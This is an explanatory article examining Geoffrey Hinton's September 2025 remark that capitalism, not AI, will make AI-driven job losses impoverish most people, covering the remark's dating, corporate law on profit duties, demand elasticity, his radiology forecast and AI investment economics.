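# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that capitalism, not AI, is to blame for AI-driven inequality

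## What Hinton said and when

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's AI. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, that this would cause mass unemployment and much higher profits, and that most people would end up poorer. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025), a report in the American business magazine Fortune.

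The first three of the remark's four sentences forecast what will happen to work and incomes, and the last assigns blame. Someone could accept the forecast without accepting the blame, or the reverse, and evidence about jobs will not by itself settle what is to blame for job losses.

### Hinton's background

A neural network is a program built from many simple units with adjustable connections between them. It learns from examples rather than hand-written rules, using a training procedure that changes the strength of the connections until its answers improve. Hinton studied psychology at Cambridge, graduating in 1970, and then took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. In 1986 he published a paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly.

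For decades most of the field thought neural networks were the wrong approach. Asked in June 2025 why people call him the "godfather of AI", Hinton said that few researchers had believed neural networks could work, while a rival school held that AI had to rest on logic (The Singju Post, 2025). The rival school lost considerable support in 2012, when AlexNet, a network that Hinton designed with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the field's main image-recognition contest. Google bought their small company the next year for $44 million, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. He is now University Professor Emeritus of computer science at Toronto (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils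 of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

Hinton is not an economist, though his uncle Colin Clark was. His expertise bears on what AI systems will be able to do, and so on whether a company *could* replace its staff with them. It gives him no special authority on what then happens to wages, profits or employment, so his argument on those points has to stand on its merits.

His opinion on jobs has also changed. In 2018 he expected AI to take over routine tasks but said it was not going to replace people. By October 2023 the labour market was his most pressing worry about AI, Fortune (2023) reported, and he had told CBS's 60 Minutes that he feared a whole class of people would be out of work. He had therefore made essentially the same forecast nearly two years before he gave it to the Financial Times.

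Hinton left Google in May 2023, and his accounts of why differ somewhat. At the time, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He told the Financial Times that this was not the reason. He said he left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. Since he was leaving anyway, he said, he could talk about the risks.

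### The date of the remark

Hinton made the remark in a Financial Times interview that most likely appeared on Friday 5 September 2025. The exact day is inferred from *77-Year-Old 'Godfather of AI' Says His Girlfriend Dumped Him Via ChatGPT* (Shibu, 2025), which was published on Monday 8 September and refers to "a Friday interview" with the newspaper. Fortune's report followed on Saturday 6 September. People often date the remark to January 2026, about four months too late.

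The confusion probably began with Fortune, which ran its report again on 12 January 2026. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, has the old headline and nearly all of the old text, with small changes such as "last year" after the mention of the interview. A closing note gives 6 September 2025 as the date of the earlier version. Not everything got an update: a line expecting layoffs to rise "in the coming months" went from the September text into the January one as it stood. To make matters worse, the web address of the September report now opens Ma (2026), so a reader who follows an old link sees a January date at the top and finds the correction only at the bottom. (Another Fortune address for the report has a 2023 date in its path. That is simply an error, since Ma gives Hinton's age as 77 and he did not turn 77 until December 2024.)

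Other outlets repeated the vague date. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Predicts Surge In Unemployment* has a present-tense headline and attributes the quotation to "an interview in September", without giving the year or mentioning the Financial Times. The Indian broadcaster probably worked from the January republication, because it dates two of Hinton's other comments to "August 2025" and "June 2025", as the January text does, while the September text had only "last month" and "in June". NDTV did not call the remark new, but someone reading the article in 2026 could easily have thought it was.

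Hinton made the capitalism remark in September 2025, when, as Ma wrote, layoffs had not spiked. In late October, Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs, and Fortune (2025) covered them alongside Hinton's warnings, correctly dating the remark to September. Someone who believes he spoke in January may think he was commenting on that autumn's layoffs, which came after he spoke.

### How sure Hinton was

In the same interview Hinton said that nobody knows what AI will bring, and that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". Taken literally, this criticism applies to his own forecast, which begins with the words "What's actually going to happen".

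Hinton can be read more charitably. His caveat was about AI as a whole, which he thought might turn out "amazingly good" or "amazingly bad", and it doesn't rule out guesses. He may regard employers' wish to save on wages as a much safer guess than anything about the long-run fate of humanity. He may also have said "actually" in reply to a more optimistic view, in which case the word adds emphasis and is little evidence of his confidence. The early coverage doesn't settle this. Business Today's *AI will drive profits but wipe out jobs, warns godfather of AI* (2025) and Political Wire's *The AI Future* (2025) both put the caveat close to the remark, but they omit the question Hinton was answering, as does Ma. NDTV left out the caveat, which makes the forecast look much more confident.

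Hinton used softer words two months later, in a public conversation with US senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying "It seems very likely to a large number of people" that AI will bring massive unemployment. This describes what many people expect, though he plainly counted himself among them.

Hinton's remark about jobs is best taken as a guess he thinks likely, though he phrased it as a certainty. It is also vague, because it gives no probability, no date and no unemployment rate that would count as "massive". Neither five years of slowly rising joblessness nor five years of full employment would clearly settle whether he was right. He has been more specific about a far more speculative danger, giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once it exceeds human intelligence.

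### The argument in five premises

Hinton was talking to a journalist and did not lay out a formal argument. His four sentences nevertheless contain five separate claims:

1. Firms will use AI to replace workers.
2. This will cause mass unemployment.
3. Profits will rise, and they will go to a few people.
4. Most people will become poorer.
5. The economic system is responsible for this outcome, and the technology is not.

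The first premise departs slightly from Hinton's wording, since he spoke of "rich people" and not of firms. But it is mostly companies, owned by rich people, that hire, dismiss and buy software. Hinton also told Bloomberg TV that "the big companies are betting on it causing massive job replacement", in an interview that Fortune (2025) quoted in December.

They own capital, meaning assets that produce income for their owners, such as machines, data centres, software and company shares. Most people live mainly on pay for their work. Economists call it displacement when a firm gives an AI system even one task that a worker used to do. A customer service agent whose software now drafts the routine replies has lost a task but may keep the job for years. "Replace workers" could therefore describe anything from a change in how people spend their day to the closing of whole departments. Hinton must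 mean something close to the closing of departments, because smaller changes would not cause mass unemployment.

Even then, technological unemployment would not follow automatically. It arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. If machines eliminate a million jobs in a year and employers create a million others that the same people can do, many lives are disrupted but unemployment need not rise. The argument therefore needs a further claim about the supply of new work, which the four sentences do not contain. NDTV reports that Hinton believes new jobs will come, but not enough to replace those lost. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, instead expects AI to transform jobs and create new roles. Hinton does think healthcare jobs are safe, because patients would happily absorb five times as much care if doctors became five times as efficient.

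Profits and poverty are easier to keep apart with the help of the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, with most of the rest going to owners of capital. Take an invented economy with an income of 100 a year, of which workers receive 60. The labour share is 60%. Now suppose that AI raises national income to 120:

| | National income | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labour share |
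|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After AI, pay unchanged | 120 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| After AI, pay falls | 120 | 54 | 66 | 45% |

In the middle row, the owners' income has grown by half and the workers as a group have lost nothing. Profits have soared, as the third premise predicts, but the fourth premise is false because nobody need be poorer than before. Workers as a group lose money only in the bottom row. Hinton said "poorer", and in the ordinary sense of the word his claim requires something like the bottom row. If he meant only that most people will fall further behind the rich, the middle row is enough, and his claim is much easier to defend. Whether the gains go to "a few" is a separate question that depends on how many people own the capital.

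"Richer" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to income or wealth. Income inequality is about differences in people's yearly earnings, and wealth inequality is about differences in the assets they own. Income inequality can fall while wealth inequality rises, for example if low-paid workers get a good pay rise in the same year that share prices double. In *Will AI make a few people much richer, but most people poorer?*, Frederik Anseel, the dean of the business school at the University of New South Wales, defends Hinton's sentence mainly as a claim about wealth. He argues that people who already own shares or property will get further ahead of people who have only a salary, however hard the latter work. That is plausible, but it does not show that salaries will shrink. Hinton's concern also extends beyond money. In the same interview he objected that a universal basic income, a regular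 cash payment to everyone without a means test or a work requirement, would do nothing for the dignity people get from having a job.

The last premise differs from the others because no unemployment figure could confirm it. At Georgetown Hinton spoke of unemployment "caused by AI", and in the Financial Times he said that the outcome was not AI's fault. These statements are compatible if causing something is different from being at fault for it. Heavy rain can cause a flood that is the fault of the people who neglected the drains, but blaming them assumes that the same rain would have done less harm with better drains. Hinton, a socialist, must likewise believe that the same AI under different economic arrangements would leave most people better off than he expects them to be.

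## What Hinton meant by "the capitalist system"

Hinton did not tell the Financial Times what he meant by "the capitalist system". He could have meant any of four things:

- the profit motive, together with any legal duty that directors owe to shareholders
- private ownership of capital, and especially of the computers that run AI
- weak regulation, by politicians who depend on the companies they ought to regulate
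- the greed of the rich people who run the companies

The remedy depends on what Hinton meant. If the problem is who owns the data centres, a government could buy them. If the problem is weak regulation, it could tighten the rules and leave the owners in place. If the problem is only a few greedy executives, "the capitalist system" was the wrong phrase, because replacing them with better ones would solve it. Hinton's comments on capitalism in several other interviews since 2023 support some of these readings much better than others.

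### Ownership

The best evidence that Hinton meant ownership dates from the week he left Google. In May 2023 he told the Guardian that he was a socialist and objected to private ownership of the media and of the "means of computation", as Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. The phrase adapts Karl Marx's "means of production", the land, factories and tools that people need to make things. Marx thought their owners could keep much of what other people produced with them. Hinton substituted computers, presumably because a company with enough computers may be able to do without many of its workers. On this view AI raises inequality directly, because the owners keep the wages those workers lose.

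Hinton did not follow this up with a plan for public ownership. He told the Guardian that he was "not a policy guy" and could see no simple solution. He was also surprisingly kind to Google, which he thought behaved as responsibly as anyone could expect of a company in a capitalist system. He objected that the law obliged Google to serve its shareholders, which he called "a very different thing" from serving everybody. So even in his most socialist interview, he objected to companies' aims as well as their ownership.

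Hinton came close to the ownership argument again in June 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether AI would increase wealth inequality, Hinton replied that in a society that shared things fairly, a big rise in productivity should make everybody better off. But he said the people AI replaces will be worse off, while the companies that supply and use it will be much better off. This is probably the clearest version of what he told the Financial Times three months later. His complaint is about the distribution of income, though, which a government can change through taxes and benefits without owning data centres.

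In November 2026 Hinton told the London newspaper City AM that Britain's growing dependence on a handful of American technology companies was "very dangerous", according to Koopman (2026) in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*. This is an objection to concentrated foreign control, which a few large, privately owned British companies would partly address.

### Profit and regulation

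Hinton spoke mostly favourably about capitalism on the podcast. He told Bartlett that it had "done very well for us" and had produced plenty of goods and services, according to the Singju Post's transcript. He saw a problem when the most profitable thing a company can do is bad for people. In those cases, he thought regulation should change what is profitable, so that a company has to do something useful to maximise its profits.

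He gave Google Search and YouTube as examples. He thought Google Search needed no regulation because it simply made information available, but that YouTube does need it. People click on videos that make them indignant, so YouTube shows them more and more extreme ones because the clicks bring in advertising revenue. Economists would call the resulting damage to public life an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides.

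Google owns YouTube, so both products have the same shareholders and top management. Hinton objected only to the one where, in his view, pursuing profit no longer benefited the public. If private ownership or greedy bosses were the problem, he should have objected to both.

Hinton also trusts well-regulated private companies with his own money. He said that no Canadian bank came close to failing in 2008, and he credited regulation. He has divided his family's savings among three Canadian banks, though, in case a cyberattack brings one down. When Bartlett asked for his message to world leaders, he recommended "highly regulated capitalism", which he said "seems to work best".

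Hinton said that it is politicians' job to decide what harms society, and that it is "not so good" if the companies own the politicians. He made a similar point about climate change, where he thinks the outcome will depend on whether governments can control the energy companies' lobbyists. In his account, weak regulation is therefore hard to separate from the profit motive, because companies spend some of their profit on politics, and that is part of the reason nobody stops them from pursuing profit in harmful ways.

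His demands became more specific in 2026. On a podcast in October, he argued that developers should have to prove their most powerful models are safe before releasing them, as drug companies do with new medicines. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he also said AI development would not stop, partly because the economic interests behind it are so strong. A week later, he and hundreds of other scientists called in an open letter for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

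He returned to medicines in a Guardian interview of 3 November. According to Sina's Chinese translation, *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), he called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. His example was thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He said people had learned from it not to let companies sell first and face lawsuits later, which is how he thinks big technology companies want governments to treat AI. All of these proposals would leave the companies in private hands.

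They also have little to do with jobs. Thalidomide was a defective product, but an AI customer service agent might answer every question correctly, pass any safety test and put thousands of people out of work because it is so good. A regulator could in principle count the lost jobs as a harm, but it would be a very different sort of agency from one that tests medicines. Hinton seems aware of this gap. When the podcast conversation turned to policies against job losses and inequality, he said "it's not obvious what to do about it". Regulation is his general answer to the faults of capitalism, but he offered no particular regulation for the fault he would later describe to the Financial Times.

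### Greed

Hinton's remark began with "rich people" and is easily heard as an accusation against them. He has accused some of them of worse. He told Bartlett that Elon Musk has "no moral compass". He also suspected that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had started to play down the dangers of AI for money, then corrected this to some combination of money and power. In June 2025 he declined to judge Altman's character because he didn't know him. By November 2026 he did not trust Altman at all, and said that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta understood the risks but would rather make money, according to Sina.

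This is the strongest support for the greed reading. But Hinton was talking about the risks of AI in general, including attacks on power grids and banks, and a person can be reckless about those without wanting anyone to lose their job. Later the same month he reportedly said that mass unemployment is an unintended consequence of AI leaders' attempt to make huge profits.

The evidence for that comment is poor. It appears in Sina Finance's *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (2026), an article labelled at the end as AI-generated. The article credits a report of 25 November by the technology site InfoQ and connects the comment with Hinton's public dispute with Jensen Huang, but doesn't specify where or when Hinton made it. It gives only a second-hand paraphrase in Chinese, so the exact wording is unreliable.

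It is believable mainly because Hinton had told Fortune much the same thing in August 2025, about three weeks before the Financial Times interview. He said that researchers were following their curiosity, but "for the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, first published by Fortune that August).

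This is compatible with his claim that big companies are betting on AI to replace workers. A company that buys software to shrink its payroll does not need the workers it replaces to stay unemployed, and would probably be glad if someone else hired them. Mass unemployment could therefore happen without unusual greed.

Hinton also tends to explain good behaviour by incentives. He praised Google for holding back its early chatbots, but suggested that it may have done so to protect its reputation, whereas OpenAI had none and could take the risk. He does not treat wanting money as a vice either. He auctioned his company to the big technology firms because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties.

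He spoke about AI again at the Sana AI Summit in New York, in the week before 5 June 2026. The web address of TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) includes the words "capitalism is driving blind AI development", although the headline is about his idea of giving AI a maternal instinct. If those words are a fair summary, he was still blaming the system, but an editor wrote them and they add very little to his statements elsewhere.

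### Do companies have to maximise profit?

Hinton has claimed at least twice that the law leaves companies no choice but to pursue profit. He said it of Google in 2023, and in 2025 he said that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits". Many people believe this. American courts do roughly agree that a business corporation exists to maximize profits, but they mostly won't force one to do so.

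The usual authority is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company, which had far more cash than it needed. He stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to build an enormous new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and had started making cars of their own, sued him. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to block the new plant, which was arguably the larger part of Ford's plan, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

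Company law in the United States is mainly state law, so a Michigan judgment does not bind courts in Delaware, where many of the largest companies are incorporated. A better authority for Hinton is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware decision about the classified advertising site Craigslist. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the site and let people post most advertisements free. eBay held about 28% of the shares. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a scheme that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more, and argued that they were protecting the site's culture of public service. The court struck the scheme down. It held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for the benefit of its stockholders, and cannot defend a policy openly meant to do otherwise. However, the court did not order Craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements.

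The US Supreme Court seemed to take the opposite view in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The religious family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to paying for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. The court held that a federal law on religious freedom protected the company even though it was for-profit. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the ruling that modern corporate law does not require for-profit companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". This plainly contradicts Hinton, but the ruling is limited evidence against his claim because the court was interpreting a statute on religion, and the family owned the business, so there were no outside shareholders to complain about lost profits.

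In practice the business judgment rule matters more than any of these cases. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. In 1968 an Illinois court rejected a suit by a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team, whose president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Night games would probably have sold more tickets, but Wrigley thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that playing at night would be bad for the neighbourhood.

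Directors who keep a thousand employees whom AI could replace can argue that customers prefer talking to people, that the software may fail, or that mass layoffs would ruin morale. A court would almost certainly let their decision stand. They would take a real legal risk only if they announced, rather as Ford did, that the shareholders had already made enough money. The duty is stricter in some situations, most notably when directors sell control of a company for cash and have to seek the best price, but not when they choose between staff and software.

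Hinton's 2025 wording is the better of the two because a duty to *try* to make money leaves directors free to decide how and over what period. Neither wording justifies the idea that a company breaks the law by keeping its workers.

### Public benefit corporations

Two of the leading AI developers are public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives their directors still more freedom. Delaware created this form in 2013. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company and can pay dividends, but its charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been one since its founding in 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

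OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a month after Hinton's remark, and left a non-profit foundation in control. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. On those questions, Hinton's claim is the opposite of the truth. For ordinary commercial decisions, including any that affect jobs, directors still do the usual balancing of interests.

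This probably doesn't protect workers much. The directors decide how to strike the balance, and only shareholders can sue them over it. Those shareholders generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A call-centre worker who loses her job to Claude or ChatGPT has no claim. Companies can also give up benefit corporation status, as Musk's xAI did in Nevada in 2024. And most of the employers that might replace workers are customers of the AI developers, such as banks, retailers and insurers, and nearly all of them are ordinary companies.

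### Market pressure without the legal duty

In a passage quoted in the Substack essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton says Anthropic is "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to compete, which makes it very difficult to keep to its main goal of developing AI that is good for people. Delaware law lets Anthropic's directors put that goal ahead of profit, but pressure from competitors and investors may still prevent them from doing so.

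The same thing can happen to a company that merely uses AI. Suppose two call-centre companies each charge 100 for a contract and spend 70 on wages and 20 on everything else. One replaces half its staff with software that costs 10, which reduces its total cost from 90 to 65. It can then cut its price to 80 and still earn more than before. The other company cannot match that price without making a loss. Its directors are legally free to keep everyone, but the company will lose contracts and eventually most of the jobs.

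So Hinton can drop the word "legally" and keep most of his point. His remedy even makes more sense without it. If a legal duty forced companies to replace workers, lawmakers could repeal it, or companies could escape it by becoming public benefit corporations. Under competitive pressure, one company's restraint achieves little, so the rules have to bind all of them. Countries face a similar problem. When Bartlett suggested that regulation would handicap the United States against China, Hinton agreed and said that a country has to decide whether it wants to compete by harming its own society.

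The substitution does create problems for Hinton. Market pressure is weakest where a company has few rivals or where its shareholders cannot remove the person in charge. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so nobody can dismiss him for passing up a profit. His character therefore matters more than that of a manager in a struggling call centre, and Hinton has a better case for blaming him personally. Competition also pushes prices down, as in the example, which makes the "much higher profits" Hinton forecasts less certain.

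### Abolish or regulate?

Judging by the record, Hinton most likely meant the profit motive, operating under governments too weak or too compromised to direct it. He has complained about profit in every period since 2023, and he repeatedly proposes regulation as the remedy. Ownership is a smaller part of his meaning, and helps explain why the gains would go to "a few people". Some of his anger at particular executives is about their greed, but his forecast about jobs doesn't depend on it.

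Hinton called himself a socialist in 2023 but recommended highly regulated capitalism in 2025, and it is less clear why. He may have changed his mind, or he may favor public ownership in principle but think regulation is more likely to work. Many people in Britain and Canada also use "socialist" loosely, for anyone who wants high taxes, strong public services and firm control of private business. Hinton's 2023 objection to private ownership of the "means of computation" goes further than that, but it was a single sentence, and his later proposals do not build on it.

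In the Guardian interview of November 2026, he described two possible futures. If people fail to manage the risks of AI, there could be "a huge gap between rich and poor" and "society being torn apart", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. If they succeed, there could be what he called radical abundance. He did not say that the good future required getting rid of private companies. He wants to regulate capitalism, so when he blamed "the capitalist system" in the Financial Times, he most likely meant the loosely regulated kind that AI companies now operate in. If so, he was blaming governments as well as companies.

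## Whether companies will use AI to replace workers

A company under competitive pressure will replace staff with AI if the software does the work well enough and costs less. It is harder to predict how many jobs will disappear, because a company that can produce more cheaply may also sell more and still need most of its staff. Hinton has given two arguments that the losses will be large, one based on how much faster AI makes people work and the other on how much technology companies have spent on AI.

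### The complaint letters

Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Reading a complaint, thinking about it and writing a reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot, checks the draft and occasionally asks for a revision, which takes about five minutes. Hinton told Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that his niece can therefore do the work of five people and that the health service needs a fifth as many people in her job, according to the Singju Post's transcript.

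In this example, the niece keeps her job and, with the chatbot, replaces four of her colleagues. Hinton expects a lot of replacement to happen this way, with one person and an AI assistant doing what ten people did before. He accepts the popular line that a human using AI will take your job, but doesn't find it reassuring, because employers will need far fewer people for many jobs.

The argument works only if the number of letters stays roughly the same. That is a fair assumption for complaints, since making replies easier to write does not lead people to complain more about a hospital, though patients may well use chatbots to write more complaints. Hinton does not assume that demand stays the same for every job. He thinks health care is "elastic", meaning that people would use much more of it if it cost less.

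Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds to a change in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity by about 0.5%. Suppose labour is a service's only cost, the price falls in line with that cost, and the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price. If workers become five times as fast, the price falls to a fifth and customers buy 5^*e* times as much. Each unit needs a fifth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 5^*e* / 5, or 5^(*e* − 1).

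| Elasticity of demand | Output, if labour is the only cost | Jobs, if labour is the only cost | Jobs, if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 20% of old level | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% | 26% |
| 1 | 5 times | 100% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% | 43% |

In the third column, employment neither rises nor falls when the elasticity is one. Hinton's health care example fits this case exactly. If people get five times as much care for the same price, they spend what they spent before, and the number of doctors does not change.

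The last column shows that jobs are harder to save when half the cost is rent, equipment and so on. Making workers five times as fast then cuts the total cost only to 60% of what it was, so prices fall much less and sales grow much less. The elasticity would have to be about 3.2 to save every job, which is very high.

Prices may not fall at all. A company with few rivals can leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit. Customers then have no reason to buy more, so jobs fall to 20% of their previous level no matter how elastic demand is. Hinton's forecasts of higher profits and fewer jobs therefore support each other, at least in industries with weak competition.

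The formula is limited to one industry. Customers who pay less for one service have money left to spend on others, which somebody has to produce, so even the 80% job loss in the top row is not a forecast of unemployment. Elasticity also changes over time. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth by about 98% during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because people had owned very little clothing and bought much more as it got cheaper. Once they had plenty, further productivity gains reduced employment.

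Hinton thinks that most jobs are unlike health care, but he has not offered evidence that they are a majority. His usual example is call centres. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a transcript of his June appearance on the Big Technology podcast, he says that demand for call centres is "not so elastic" and that AI will replace all of the staff. The interviewer passed on a reply from people who build AI software for call centres, who say that AI handles the password resets, human agents spend longer on the difficult calls, and the company gets more value from each conversation.

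Some companies will probably do this, such as a bank that wants to keep a wealthy customer. But Hinton had just pointed out that call-centre workers are often poorly trained and badly paid. Employers that have never thought good calls worth paying for are unlikely to start paying for them when a cheaper option is available.

### Radiology

Hinton has been wrong about jobs before. In 2016 he told an audience at a hospital that people should "stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better than these doctors at interpreting medical scans within five years. Jones (2026) points out in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that employers still want radiologists a decade later, and The Decoder reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* that there are still too few.

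Two statistics often quoted against Hinton are less damaging than they look. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (2026) cites a study in which the number of practising American radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, but half of that period came before Hinton's forecast. The other study projects further growth of 26% to 40% by 2055, depending on the number of training places. It mainly projects how many radiologists will be available to hire, and is much weaker evidence of how many radiologists hospitals will want once AI reads most scans. The continuing shortage of radiologists is better evidence of that demand.

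Jones and his co-author Patrick O'Donnell, who both run training programmes, also report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labour market of its size. But technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images. If AI makes interpretation cheaper and doctors order more scans, hospitals will need more technologists, so this shortage is weak evidence about the job Hinton said would disappear.

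Hinton himself calls it "a bad prediction". On the podcast he gave two reasons besides timing: cheaper readings meant more scans, and he had not understood what radiologists do. He had based his view of the whole profession on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job in which he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and discuss treatment with patients, and some carry out procedures.

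An example shows how much the second mistake matters. Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of a radiologist's time (an invented figure) and AI makes it five times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours would then take 68, so the radiologist would be about 1.5 times as productive rather than five times. With an elasticity of 0.5 and labour as the only cost, 82% of the jobs would remain, compared with 45% if reading scans were the whole job. The same correction applies to Hinton's niece if her job involves more than answering letters.

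In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that his timing was off by a factor of two or perhaps three, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of the interview. That would move the date from 2021 to between 2026 and 2031. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but when the podcast interviewer asked whether there would then be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. This is a much bigger retreat than a change of date, because his most famous forecast about a profession now covers only one of its tasks.

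Hinton's mistake about radiology doesn't refute his view of call centres, since he considers radiology elastic work and call centres inelastic, but it does give a reason to doubt his ability to tell the two kinds of work apart. He was roughly right about where the technology was heading and wrong about employment, because he knew a lot about neural networks and not much about radiologists. He probably doesn't know much more about most of the other jobs he expects AI to replace.

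### Can AI investment pay off without replacing workers?

Hinton also argues that companies would have to replace human labour to make money from their investments in AI. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (2025), Ma reports that Bloomberg TV asked him on 31 October 2025 whether the spending could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," he replied.

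He made a weaker claim to Bernie Sanders the following month. Fortune reported him saying that selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply was "one of the main sources of money" for data centres and chips. On Newsnight he apparently returned to the stronger claim, saying that subscriptions could never recover an investment of around a trillion dollars. That wording comes from Stellar Moments. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* quotes the same interview, but only on the dangers of AI in general.

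At the time of Hinton's Bloomberg interview, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend $420 billion on buildings and equipment in the next fiscal year. Their plans for 2026 now add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Some of this pays for things like warehouses, but most of it is for AI.

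To justify their 2026 spending alone, the four companies would have to earn about $170 billion a year from it for six years, after paying for electricity and salaries. This assumes that what they buy lasts six years on average and that investors want a 10% return. If the companies keep spending at this rate, they would need to earn about $1 trillion a year.

Chatbot subscriptions won't cover that. More than a billion people use AI, but most pay nothing. Even if a billion of them each paid $20 a month, the total would be $240 billion a year. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and still made an operating loss. Hinton is right that the big money has to come from something other than home chatbot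 subscriptions, and business customers are the obvious source.

But businesses can buy AI without replacing anyone. A company with 100 workers who cost $100,000 each might spend $10,000 per worker on AI, or $1 million in all. It could recover the money by dismissing ten of them, or by having them produce enough extra to earn another $1 million from customers. The AI developer receives $1 million either way. Which happens depends mostly on whether customers want the extra output, so the investment argument also depends on the elasticity of demand. It explains why developers might advertise their products as substitutes for staff, but it is not really independent evidence that employers will use them that way.

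Companies can also make money from AI in ways that have little to do with payroll. Meta, which plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, has long earned nearly all its money from advertising, and AI can make advertising more profitable by choosing better which ads to show to whom. Companies may also sell new products, such as new medicines. In the Bloomberg interview, Hinton himself said that AI would do "tremendous good" in health care and education, and people spend a great deal on both.

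Hinton said the investors are betting on replacement, and they may be wrong despite the size of the bet. He pointed to one way this could happen when he complained on Newsnight that the companies had not thought through what follows if a very large number of people lose their jobs. Unemployed people buy less, so the employers who bought the software would have fewer customers. Hinton's weaker claim, that replacing labour is one of the main ways to make AI pay, is quite believable, but saying it "can't" pay otherwise goes too far.

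### Displacement and new tasks

Both arguments leave out what happens to the rest of the economy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a standard way to think about this in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and separate three effects of new technology:

- **Displacement.** Machines take over tasks from people, which reduces the labour share.
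- **Productivity.** Production gets cheaper, so national income grows and employers want more labour for the tasks that people still do.
- **New tasks.** Technology creates work in which people have an advantage over machines, which raises the labour share again.

Total wages are national income multiplied by the labour share. In an economy with an income of 100 and 100 equally valuable tasks, people who do 60 of the tasks would earn 60. If AI takes over 12 of their tasks, the labour share falls to 48%, and national income would have to grow by 25% for total wages to get back to 60. If it grows by only 10%, wages fall to about 53. If the economy also gains ten new tasks that only people can do, people do 58 tasks out of 110. The labour share is then about 53%, and growth of about 14% is enough to bring wages back to 60.

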